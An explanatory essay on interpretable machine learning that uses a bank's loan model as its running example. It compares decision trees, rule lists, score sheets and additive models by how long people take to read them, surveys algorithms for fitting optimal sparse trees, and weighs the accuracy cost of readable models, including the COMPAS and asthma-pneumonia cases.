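These questions all concern a single case. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied sufficient reasons that must hold globally, meaning that the same set of inputs determines the output for every applicant. For linear models, the smallest such set is hard to find, although the smallest reason for one case can be found quickly. The reverse is true for trees. For networks, the global problem is also easier than the local one, though both are hard.

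The reversal happens because a single case can have exponentially many minimal reasons, while a model has exactly one minimal global set. A program that drops inputs one at a time will reach that set in any order. Bassan and colleagues also show that every input outside the set is irrelevant to every case, which is useful to a regulator. If a tree has an input for gender, a program can quickly establish whether gender ever affects the output. (It can't rule out that another input acts as a stand-in for gender.)

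But the global set only lists inputs, and the list for the four-line loan tree also fits 217 other lending rules. A regulator who wants to know how the model uses these inputs still has to read the tree.

### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness result means that every known fast method fails on some models in a class, but the bank's model may not be one of them. Training might tend to produce easier models, or the model might be small. If the bank's network had 30 yes-or-no inputs, there would be about a billion possible applicants, and a computer could run the network on all of them. With 100 inputs there would be about 10³⁰, which is too many to run. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation, and suggest looking for the properties that make a particular class of models hard to explain in practice.

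The results also don't give a single ranking of models. Counting is easier for trees than for linear models, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models, so the bank has to know which question its applicants will ask. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) concludes that even models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain. This is true of some questions in the worst case, but a clerk may still be able to follow every path through a tree in under a minute.

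"Fast" also means fast for a computer. A program can find the smallest change for a tree with a million leaves, but nobody will read that tree. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions involve people.

### Reading a neural network

A person can follow one case through a decision tree much faster than they can read the whole tree. But when a bank scores applicants with a neural network, tracing one applicant's score takes about as long as reading the whole network, because the score depends on calculations in every unit. At one parameter a second, without a break, reading a network with a trillion parameters would take about 31,700 years.

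Even unlimited time wouldn't solve the problem, because a single parameter means almost nothing on its own. Suppose one unit multiplies an applicant's debt by 3. If the unit's total is negative for that applicant, it outputs zero and the 3 has no effect. Otherwise, the effect depends on what the next layer does with the output. The 3 could also become a 6 without changing any applicant's score, as long as the unit's other parameters were doubled too and the ones that the next layer applies to its output were halved. By contrast, changing the 40 per cent in the loan tree would change who gets a loan.

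A patient reader could still calculate any applicant's score by hand. But to say how the network treats a whole group of people, they would need a shorter description of what many parameters do together. The parameters don't include one, so researchers have to look for it, for example in the patterns of activity inside the network.

### Testing whether a model is small enough

Before building any explanation, someone choosing a model can check whether it is small enough for the reader to inspect in the time available. They can count the comparisons or calculations the reader's task involves, then time a few of the intended readers on a sample, since five seconds per comparison is only a guess. The estimate should also include the time readers need to read the case itself.

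At five seconds per question, the clerk needs 50 seconds to follow a path through the large tree, which leaves 70 seconds of the available two minutes for everything else. The applicant can test every single change in five minutes, well within her evening. The regulator can read each question once in 85 minutes, though understanding how they fit together will take longer. With the forest, the clerk and the applicant would need far more time than they have, and the regulator would need almost 18 working weeks of 40 hours.

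The estimate can still be wrong, because people lose their place or misread a question. So the last step is to have readers predict the output for cases they haven't seen, within the real time limit. Half the cases should be approvals, so that guessing gets about half of them right. With 20 cases, a guesser has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more. But 15 is too low a pass mark for a clerk. Participants in the study by Slack and colleagues simulated trees correctly 77 per cent of the time, which would give a score of about 15. Someone at that level would get 19 or more only about 4 per cent of the time, so 19 is a more sensible pass mark.

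The questions also have to match the person's task. Questions for the applicant should be about whether a particular change would flip the output. Questions for the regulator should be about groups, such as whether the model ever approves people who have missed a payment and changed jobs in the past year, and should include groups that end up in rarely used leaves. Asking the regulator to predict a single case would only test whether they can do the clerk's job, since anyone with the tree in front of them can trace the case's path.

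## Fitting a model small enough to read

The bank would waste less work by turning its readers' time into a size limit before fitting a model than by fitting one, timing its staff on it, and starting again if they were too slow. If reading the application takes 50 of the clerk's 120 seconds, 70 remain for the model. How large a model fits into that time depends on its form, because a clerk follows only one path through a tree but has to add up every row of a score sheet. The table uses the earlier guess of five seconds for a yes-or-no question, and new guesses of seven for a row of points and ten for reading a value off a chart.

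| Form of model | What the clerk reads for one applicant | Limit for 70 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | One path | 14 questions on the longest path |
| Rule list (if-then rules in a fixed order) | Each condition until a rule applies | 14 conditions in total |
| Score sheet (points for each answer) | Every row | 10 rows |
| Additive model (a chart for each input) | One value on every chart | 7 charts |

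Fourteen questions is a loose limit, since an evenly branching tree of that depth has 16,384 leaves. The limit on leaves has to come from the time available to someone who reads the whole tree. Suppose a senior underwriter has half an hour to compare the tree with her experience of old loans, and needs three minutes per leaf. The tree can then have at most ten leaves. Experiments give some support for counting leaves. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people understood trees with fewer leaves better, and another in which people found deep trees more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

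### Growing a tree one question at a time

The usual way to fit a tree is greedy, meaning that the program picks the best next question without taking later ones into account. CART, a program from 1984, starts with all the old loans, tries every available yes-or-no question, and keeps the one that best separates the repaid loans from the defaults. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of repaid loans in the group. This is 0 for a group with only one outcome and 0.5 for an even mix. CART then splits each new group in the same way, without going back to change earlier questions, until the groups get too small. Finally, it prunes the tree by cutting off branches that add little accuracy.

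This can fail. Suppose a bank has 400 old loans to farm workers, 200 to workers who earn a monthly wage and 200 to workers who earn most of their money at harvest. In each group, 100 loans have monthly instalments and 100 fall due after the harvest. Workers repay when the schedule matches their income and default when it doesn't, so a tree with three questions and four leaves predicts every loan correctly.

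CART doesn't find that tree. Splitting the loans by type of income or by schedule leaves 100 repaid loans and 100 defaults in each group, so the impurity stays at 0.5. But 60 per cent of those who repaid own a home, against 40 per cent of those who defaulted, and home ownership is otherwise unrelated to income or schedule. Splitting by home ownership lowers the impurity to 0.48, so CART starts there. Within each new group, splitting by income or schedule alone still doesn't lower the impurity. A program that splits only when the impurity falls will stop with two leaves and 160 wrong predictions. A program that keeps splitting anyway needs eight leaves to get every loan right. Pruning can't reduce that to the four-leaf tree, because it removes branches from the bottom and the useless question is at the top.

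In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) describe the same problem in real trees, where a program may add many extra questions to undo a bad choice near the top. Rudin warns that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would do. But Babbar and colleagues report that, in two comparisons, greedy trees were on average only one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, though on some datasets the gap reached ten. A greedy tree is therefore often good enough, but the bank can't tell from the tree alone whether its data are one of the exceptions.

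### Charging for every leaf

To find the best small tree, a program needs a definition of "best" that includes size. Hu and colleagues use

*R* = error + λ × *H*,

where error is the share of old cases that the tree gets wrong, *H* is its number of leaves, and λ is a price per leaf that the user sets. The program, OSDT, looks for the tree with the lowest *R*. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth its price.

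Suppose the best trees with 4, 8 and 16 leaves get 24, 19 and 16 per cent of the bank's old loans wrong.

| Leaves | Error | *R* at λ = 0.002 | *R* at λ = 0.01 | *R* at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 0.248 | 0.28 | **0.32** |
| 8 | 19% | 0.206 | **0.27** | 0.35 |
| 16 | 16% | **0.192** | 0.32 | 0.48 |

At λ = 0.01, the tree with eight leaves has the lowest penalized error. Going from four leaves to eight reduces error by 1.25 points per added leaf, which is more than the penalty of one point, while going from eight to 16 reduces it by less than 0.4 points per added leaf.

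The size penalty applies to the tree as a whole, so a question can be worth including even if it removes no error by itself. In the farm example, asking about income first reduces error only once the schedule questions follow. The four-leaf tree has an *R* of 0.04, the greedy two-leaf tree has 0.42, and the eight-leaf tree has 0.08.

λ is not a size limit, and the same λ can give five leaves on one dataset and 15 on another. The bank could choose a λ that guarantees at most ten leaves on any data, but this would have to be above 0.05. (A tree with no questions gets at most half the cases wrong, so its *R* is at most 0.5 + λ, and 11 leaves cost more than that only if λ exceeds 0.05.) At that price the bank in the table would get four leaves and five more points of error than with eight. It does better to run the program with several values of λ, discard every tree with more than ten leaves,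 and compare the rest on loans that it kept out of the fitting. Some programs also accept a fixed limit on the number of questions.

### Proving that no better tree exists

Trying every tree is hopeless. Hu and colleagues calculate that ten yes-or-no inputs allow about 5.3 million trees with up to three levels of questions, and 9.3 × 10²⁰ with up to four. At a billion trees a second, the larger number would take almost 30,000 years. OSDT avoids this with a method called branch and bound, which rules out large groups of trees at once:

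1. Record the *R* of some reasonable tree, such as a greedy one, as the score to beat.
2. Take a partly grown tree, and divide its leaves into settled ones, which will stay as they are, and open ones, which may still get another question.
3. Work out the lowest *R* that any tree grown from it could have. To do this, count the mistakes in the settled leaves, assume that the open leaves will make none, and add λ for every leaf.
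4. If this lower bound is no better than the score to beat, discard the partly grown tree and everything that could grow from it. Otherwise, calculate its actual *R*, update the score to beat if necessary, and put its possible extensions in a queue.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty. The tree that holds the record is then optimal, because the program has either scored or ruled out every other tree.

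Suppose the score to beat is 0.27, λ is 0.01, and a partly grown tree has six leaves. Its settled leaves misclassify 20 per cent of all the loans, so the lower bound is 0.20 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.26. The tree itself might still score below 0.27, but any extension has at least seven leaves, which raises the bound to at least 0.27. The program can therefore skip all the extensions without building them.

Higher lower bounds let the program skip more trees. If two past applicants had identical inputs and only one repaid, every tree gets one of them wrong, so the program can add that mistake to the bound from the start. Hu and colleagues also prove that in an optimal tree, at least a fraction 2λ of the cases must reach each question. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 past loans, the program can ignore any question that fewer than 200 loans would reach.

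GOSDT, the successor to OSDT, also avoids solving the same problem twice. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) identifies each branch by the cases that reach it. Applicants with a steady job and a clean record form the same group whichever question came first, so GOSDT finds the best subtree for them once and stores it. For each group, it keeps a lower bound on the best possible score and an upper bound, the best score found so far. It finishes when the two bounds meet, as *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) explains.

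The program doesn't need to search some groups. Suppose the defaulters in one group make up 0.8 per cent of all the bank's old loans. If the program ends the branch there and predicts repayment, the leaf adds 0.008 for mistakes and a penalty of 0.01, or 0.018 in total. Any further question would create two leaves, whose penalties alone would add 0.02, so the program can end the branch immediately.

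The proof covers the old loans, not future ones, and only the questions that the program had available. Each possible cut-off for income is a separate yes-or-no question, so an income column with 1,000 different values yields 999 of them. Many programs save time by considering fewer. One common shortcut never puts a cut-off between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two inputs on which this shortcut lowered the best achievable accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent. A program that uses it will still report that its tree is optimal, but that is true only for the cut-offs it kept.

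### What the faster methods give up

Finding the optimal tree is hard in the worst case, and the exact programs slow down quickly as trees get deeper. Hu and colleagues designed OSDT for criminal-justice data, which may have millions of cases but only tens of inputs. SPLIT, the program by Babbar and colleagues, searches thoroughly only near the top of the tree. In their main experiments, where trees could have five levels of questions, SPLIT tried all combinations for the first two levels, assuming that a greedy method would fill in the rest. It then replaced each greedy lower part with the optimal one for the cases that reached it.

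This means the tree as a whole is not proven optimal. The lower parts are optimal given the top, but SPLIT chose the top as if the lower parts would be built greedily, so a different top might have been better. Babbar and colleagues found that the loss was negligible on their datasets, because greedy choices do little harm near the leaves, where few cases and few questions remain.

On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about ten seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. A variant called LicketySPLIT took about one second in most cases. It tries every first question, completes each tree greedily to find the best one, and then repeats the process on both branches. That would be enough for the farm loans, because after a first question about income, the greedy method picks the schedule next and gets everything right. When λ was high and the trees were tiny, all three programs took about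 a second.

*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses taken from a larger model, in one experiment an ensemble of 40 one-question trees. The resulting tree is only as good as those guesses. For inputs with many possible cut-offs, such as income, Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, report that a recent exact algorithm is practical only for trees of up to three or four levels, and often leaves a lopsided, poor tree if someone stops it early. Their alternative spreads its effort over the whole tree, so it has a good tree whenever it stops. It can still find the optimal tree if it runs to the end, but a user who stops it early gets no proof that the tree is optimal.

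A bank that retrains its tree once a month can wait 1,000 seconds. Its limit of ten leaves also keeps the tree fairly shallow, so an exact method is worth trying first. The faster programs are more useful for a bank that has hundreds of inputs or wants to fit a tree many times to see how much it changes.

### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

A rule list is a tree in which every question has a leaf on at least one side. There are far fewer rule lists than trees, which makes the search easier. With 20 inputs and a depth of up to four, Hu and colleagues count 1.9 billion lists and 9.2 × 10²⁸ trees. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, which finds the optimal list by branch and bound, with a penalty of λ for each rule. CORELS chooses from conditions that another program has already collected, so its proof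 of optimality covers only lists built from those conditions. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate conditions, it generally found the best list in seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

Its best-known product is the three-rule alternative to COMPAS that Rudin recommends. The first rule applies only to men aged 18 to 20, the second to people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third to anyone with more than three. None applies to a 22-year-old woman with one prior offence, so the model predicts no arrest. Working this out takes four comparisons, or 20 seconds at the assumed speed, and no case takes more than five comparisons.

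Angelino and colleagues tested such lists on the data from Broward County. They divided the data into ten parts and, for each part, fitted a list on the other nine and tested it on that one. The average accuracy was 66.5 per cent. COMPAS reached 66.0 per cent on the same people, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. The results varied by almost two points from part to part, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either method is more accurate. The 66.5 per cent is also an average over slightly different lists, whose age bands differ somewhat from those in the published one. Both methods are wrong for about one person in three, which a judge could easily forget when looking at such a tidy list.

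A short list doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. When the researchers included race among the candidate conditions, no optimal list used it. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black people in the data were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). They say that people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the rules, but they don't claim that their lists are fair.

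### Score sheets

Doctors and courts have long used score sheets, on which each answer earns or costs a few points. The total then corresponds to a risk. Mathematically, a score sheet is a linear model with few inputs and whole-number weights. Rudin gives an example for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, which a program called RiskSLIM produced:

| Item | Points |
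|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| A longer record of arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old man with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets 1 + 1 = 2 points and a risk of 73.1 per cent. At 30 he would have one point and a risk of 50 per cent, and at 45 he would have 1 − 1 = 0 points and a risk of 26.9 per cent. The formula for the risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − total)), but the sheet lists the results, so nobody has to calculate them. Five rows take about 35 seconds at the assumed speed, well within the clerk's limit.

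Making a score sheet by rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression can make the model much less accurate. If three inputs have weights of 0.4 each, rounding sets all three to zero, although together they add up to 1.2 points. Angelino and colleagues discuss a case from New York, where researchers wanted to help police decide whom to search for weapons. The researchers started with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded these to 3, 1 and 1. The resulting sheet allows only six thresholds. With a threshold of one point, police would search over 30 per cent of the people in the data, and with any higher threshold they would find less than a quarter of the weapons. CORELS, trained on 566,839 rows with 28 candidate conditions, produced rule lists that found at least 40 per cent of the weapons with well under 25 per cent of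 the searches.

RiskSLIM searches directly for the best whole-number weights, with a penalty for each row. This is computationally hard, as Rudin notes, because the program has to choose among combinations of whole numbers and can't adjust the weights gradually. Its predecessor, SLIM, makes score sheets for yes-or-no decisions, without the percentages. FasterRisk, from 2022, is faster but doesn't prove that its solution is optimal.

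### Additive models

Points for an age band treat everyone in the band alike. An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

*g*(prediction) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, *f*₁ is the curve for the first input, and *g* converts a probability into a number that can be any size. Suppose the starting value for a loan is 1.2. The applicant's income adds 0.5, her missed payment subtracts 0.9, and her years in the job add 0.4. The total is 1.2, which corresponds to a 77 per cent chance of repayment. She can see what each input contributed, and she can read from the income curve how a different income would have changed the total.

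The explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft researchers, is a popular additive model. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it learns the curves. The program cycles through the inputs many times. At each input, it fits a very small tree to the remaining error using that input alone, and adds the result to that input's curve. It repeats the whole process on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

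Training took 240 seconds on census data about income, 460 seconds on card transactions and 22 seconds on heart patients. Curves don't always improve a model enough to justify the extra reading. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote a benchmark that measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the income data, the boosting machine scored 0.928 and a logistic regression 0.907. On the heart data, the scores were 0.898 and 0.895, so a reader could use the logistic regression, which has a single weight for each input, and lose almost no ranking accuracy.

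*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes a neural version for insurance prices, with a separate small neural network for each curve. Nobody can read the parameters of these networks, but a chart of a network with only one input shows everything it does. The model can also force a curve to move in only one direction. The bank could use this constraint to prevent a missed payment from helping an applicant, as it did in the four-line loan tree.

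An additive model can easily become too large to read. With 30 inputs it has 30 curves, and the clerk has time for only seven charts. Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, because a high debt may matter more when income is low. Each pair needs a two-dimensional chart, and 30 inputs form 435 pairs. If the model included them all, the clerk would have to look up and add 465 values, which would take about 78 minutes at ten seconds each. Even with only ten pairs, it would take nearly seven minutes.

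Zapata Gonzalez (2026) points out in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that pairs also make the individual curves harder to interpret. If the model includes every pair, the effect of age depends on one curve and 29 two-dimensional charts. A reader who looks only at the curve has a partial explanation, even though the model is supposed to need none. The bank can avoid this by limiting the number of inputs and pairs before training. If it instead displays only the seven most important of 465 charts, the clerk can't calculate the score.

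### Small models that change or hide something

A tree that is easy to read can still change when it is retrained next month. Many trees may be almost equally good, so a few new loans can change which one is best. An extension of SPLIT that collects near-optimal trees found 27 for the COMPAS data, all with an *R* within 0.01 of the best. For a dataset of spam emails it returned 1,422, of which 850 were within that margin. A smaller penalty per leaf or rule tends to make the fitted model less stable. Angelino and colleagues found that the lists from their ten fits were nearly the same at the values of λ they used for their examples, but varied more at smaller values, which allowed longer lists.

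Additive models have the same problem. When Liyanage and Thayasivam retuned their income model to treat men and women more equally, sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, but the model's ranking score hardly changed. A reader who saw only one version could easily have mistaken the importance of sex in that model for a fact about the data.

If the tree changes every month, the clerk has to learn new rules each time. The bank can avoid this by keeping its current tree until a new one does clearly better on recent loans. Having several near-optimal trees to choose from can also help the bank, because they are good candidates for the timing tests that Lage, Ross and colleagues used to pick a model.

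The inputs may also be less readable than the model, as in the tree trained on anonymous scores. This happens in practice with the card-transaction data, where the boosting machine produces neat curves for quantities that no reader can name. A penalty per leaf even encourages the use of such inputs. If the bank buys a credit score from an outside company, the best tree might have only one question, whether the score is above 640, because the score combines so much information. The penalty set by λ depends on the number of leaves, not on how much a reader would have to learn to understand them. The bank should therefore remove any input that its staff cannot explain, then fit the tree and check how much the error rises.

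## What a readable model costs in accuracy

A bank that limits its tree to ten leaves and removes every input its staff can't explain may make more wrong decisions. Researchers disagree about how many more. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When the data come as a table with meaningful columns, Rudin often finds no significant difference between neural networks or forests and much simpler models, such as logistic regressions and rule lists. The opposing argument is that a size limit can't improve the best achievable fit, because a program that may pick a tree of any size can still pick one with ten leaves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes a similar point about additive models, which lose performance on data where combinations of several inputs matter most.

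### The best possible model and the one the bank gets

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Under the logical argument, the loss can be zero, and Rudin denies only that it must be greater than zero. The argument also compares the best possible model in each class, whereas a bank uses the model its software fits to a limited number of noisy records of past loans. The invented figures below show how this difference can reverse which model is more accurate.

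| Model | Best possible error | Error after training on 2,000 loans | Error after training on 200,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-leaf tree | 17.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Neural network | 16.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% |

The best possible network beats the best possible tree by 1.5 percentage points. But 2,000 loans are too few to estimate thousands of parameters accurately, so the network fits coincidences, such as a run of good payers born in March, and does worse than the tree on new applicants. With 200,000 loans, most of these coincidences average out and the network does better. Researchers could therefore correctly report a trade-off between readability and accuracy on the large dataset and none on the small one.

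Rudin also objects to comparing models on a dataset that never changes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the data included free-text repair tickets and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of this data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. The logical argument doesn't cover this case, since it compares models with the same inputs. A team could still train a black box on the corrected data, though Rudin reports that the most accurate models in this project were sparse.

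### The Rashomon set

In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used the idea to explain why simple models so often do well. For a class of models *F* and a margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model *f* in *F* for which

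error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of *F*. For a finite class, the ratio is the share of models that are nearly as good as the best.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose a bank asks whether an applicant has a clean payment record, a steady job and low debt. As before, there are 256 possible lending rules. The bank has 100 old loans for each combination of answers.

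| Good answers | Repaid, out of 100 | Best rule | One-question rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90 | Approve | Approve |
| Record and job | 80 | Approve | Approve |
| Record and debt | 80 | Approve | Approve |
| Record only | 49 | Refuse | Approve |
| Job and debt | 51 | Approve | Refuse |
| Job only | 49 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Debt only | 49 | Refuse | Refuse |
| None | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |

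The best rule approves anyone with at least two good answers. It gets 256 of the 800 loans wrong, or 32 per cent, and needs a tree with six leaves. The one-question rule uses only the payment record and gets 260 wrong, or 32.5 per cent. Four groups are almost evenly split, so reversing the decision for any one of them adds only two errors. With θ at one percentage point, or eight loans, the bank can decide all four groups either way, which gives 2⁴ = 16 near-best rules and a ratio of 6.25 per cent.

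If the four even groups instead split nine to one, with the same majorities, the best rule's error falls to 12.5 per cent. No other rule comes within a point of it, so the ratio drops to 0.4 per cent. The one-question rule still gets 32.5 per cent wrong, which is now 20 points worse than the best rule instead of half a point. The gap was smaller in the first version because the noise made the best rule worse, not because it made the simple rule better.

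Semenova and colleagues give a more general argument, which goes like this:

1. Take a class of 100,000 complicated models with a Rashomon ratio of 1 per cent, so that 1,000 of them are near-best.
2. Suppose that 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and that they are spread through the class like a random draw.
3. Each simple model then has a 1 per cent chance of being near-best.
4. The chance that all 526 miss is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent, so at least one simple model is almost certainly near-best.

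If the ratio were 0.1 per cent, the same assurance would take 5,156 simple models. At 5 per cent it would take 104.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Semenova and colleagues admit is artificial because nobody picks simple models at random. They therefore prove another version, which assumes that every near-best complicated model *g* has a simple model *f* whose outputs are within a distance δ of its own, and that such a difference changes the error by at most *K*δ, for some fixed number *K*. If *g* is within θ − *K*δ of the best error, then *f* is within θ, which puts it in the Rashomon set. A larger Rashomon set has room for more models like *g* that are far apart, and so for more of the simple models near them.

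In these proofs, a "simple" model is one from a smaller class, and it may still be too long to read. One approximation that Semenova and colleagues list divides the input space into *N* fixed blocks and makes one prediction for each. Its guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, halving that error takes over a billion (2³⁰) times as many blocks. They also say most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

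*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an indirect check as a rule of thumb. The bank runs several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search for a small model is more likely to succeed.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) extends the argument to how analysts respond to noise. Noisy outcomes make a model's results vary more from sample to sample. An analyst who notices that a complicated model does badly on new cases switches to a simpler class, for example by penalizing size more heavily. Near-best models make up a larger share of that class, but "near-best" here means close to the best simple model, which could still be much less accurate than the best complicated one. The bank can't work out that gap from the ratio alone, so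 it has to test both kinds.

### Comparisons on tables of data

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), an early test with people, compared models in two areas of public policy and measured how well participants could predict a model's output or identify its most important input. It found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but it also didn't find that participants understood the supposedly readable models better than the black boxes.

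Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables of data. They tuned every model extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, which fits the account of limited data above. This advantage narrowed over time. The review used the best result for each kind of model from every paper, which favours whichever kind the researchers tried in more versions.

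Both studies test additive models, which can have far more charts than a clerk has time for. They don't show that a ten-leaf tree would do as well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives some idea of the difference, since it compares readable models with each other on 216 datasets. On the 137 where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. Single trees and linear models did clearly worse. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, most methods overlapped, with the boosting machine slightly ahead. A bank that predicts whether people will repay may therefore lose little by using a small tree, while one that predicts how much money it will lose on each loan should expect a larger penalty. (The trees in the study could have up to six levels of questions, so some may have had many more than ten leaves.)

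Restricting a model to inputs that people understand may also reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and the other about smokers. They kept the five best-understood inputs from the ten most useful, and report that the models still classified well. The raters were not necessarily the intended readers, so a bank, for example, would have to ask its own staff.

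Newer black boxes may widen the gap. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. The bank gives it records of old loans together with a new application, and it makes a prediction without further training. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, one such model, TabPFN v2, took 2.8 seconds in 2025 to beat combinations of models tuned for four hours, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the latest such models win about 83 per cent of comparisons with boosted trees and tuned networks on a benchmark run by the company NeuralkAI, though a win rate doesn't measure how large the wins are.

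AIMultiple, an industry analysis site, scores models by how well they rank cases, as the boosting machine's benchmark did. On its smallest numeric datasets, the foundation model LimiX-2 averaged 0.937 and logistic regression 0.912. When the tables also contained categories, such as type of job, logistic regression fell to 0.775. On medium-sized mixed tables, LimiX-2 reached 0.855, two points more than the best older model, also a black box, made of boosted trees. These are one site's averages, and logistic regression isn't the strongest readable model, but the earlier studies of additive models don't show how those models compare with LimiX-2.

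The same technology may also improve readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces all the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The bank could then make its predictions from curves that its staff can see.

### Images, speech and open-ended text

No model short enough to read comes close to large networks on photographs, speech or open-ended text. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and Zapata Gonzalez disputes a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only for tabular data. Part of the reason is that each input means little by itself. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a dog can appear anywhere in it, in any light. A path through a decision tree with 14 questions would use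 at most 14 of those numbers. Speech presents the same difficulty, since digital recordings often have 16,000 measurements a second.

Text models are hard to make readable because they have to contain so much information. A model that translates contracts must contain a dictionary in some form. Reading 50,000 entries at five seconds each would take 69 hours, and that wouldn't cover the grammar. A short model might manage a narrow task, such as spotting complaints by checking for 20 words, but it can't write a reply. Some researchers instead make parts of a large network readable, which also reduces accuracy.

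### Costs that accuracy leaves out

Readable models often take more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that models designed to stay small took much longer to train, and called this an "interpretability tax". The extra time hardly matters to a bank that fits one tree a month. Staff time probably costs more than computing, because someone who knows the business has to choose inputs, read drafts of the model and investigate whatever looks odd. The team working on New York's grid got its improvements from this kind of work.

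A readable model is also easy to copy. Rudin notes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a three-rule list instead, and sees no clear way to make money from such a list. This matters less to a bank, which earns its money from loans, though a competitor could still learn the bank's lending rules from the explanations it gives applicants.

Average accuracy can hide which cases a simpler model gets wrong. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that additive models that use few inputs often do worse on the rarer classes than those that use more. If only one borrower in 20 defaults, a bank that simplified its model could miss many more defaults with almost no change in overall accuracy.

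### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for accepting lower accuracy in exchange for a readable model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with a ranking score of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a readable set of rules learned from the same data included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

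The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose the logistic regression.

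Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with data on 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They fitted an additive model with terms for some pairs of inputs, and it ranked patients by risk about as well as a random forest. It had learned the same pattern, that asthma reduced the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see this on the charts and remove or redraw that part of the model.

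An accuracy test would not have caught the mistake, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Correcting the model would probably have lowered its measured accuracy. A reader had to know enough medicine to see that the pattern was absurd.

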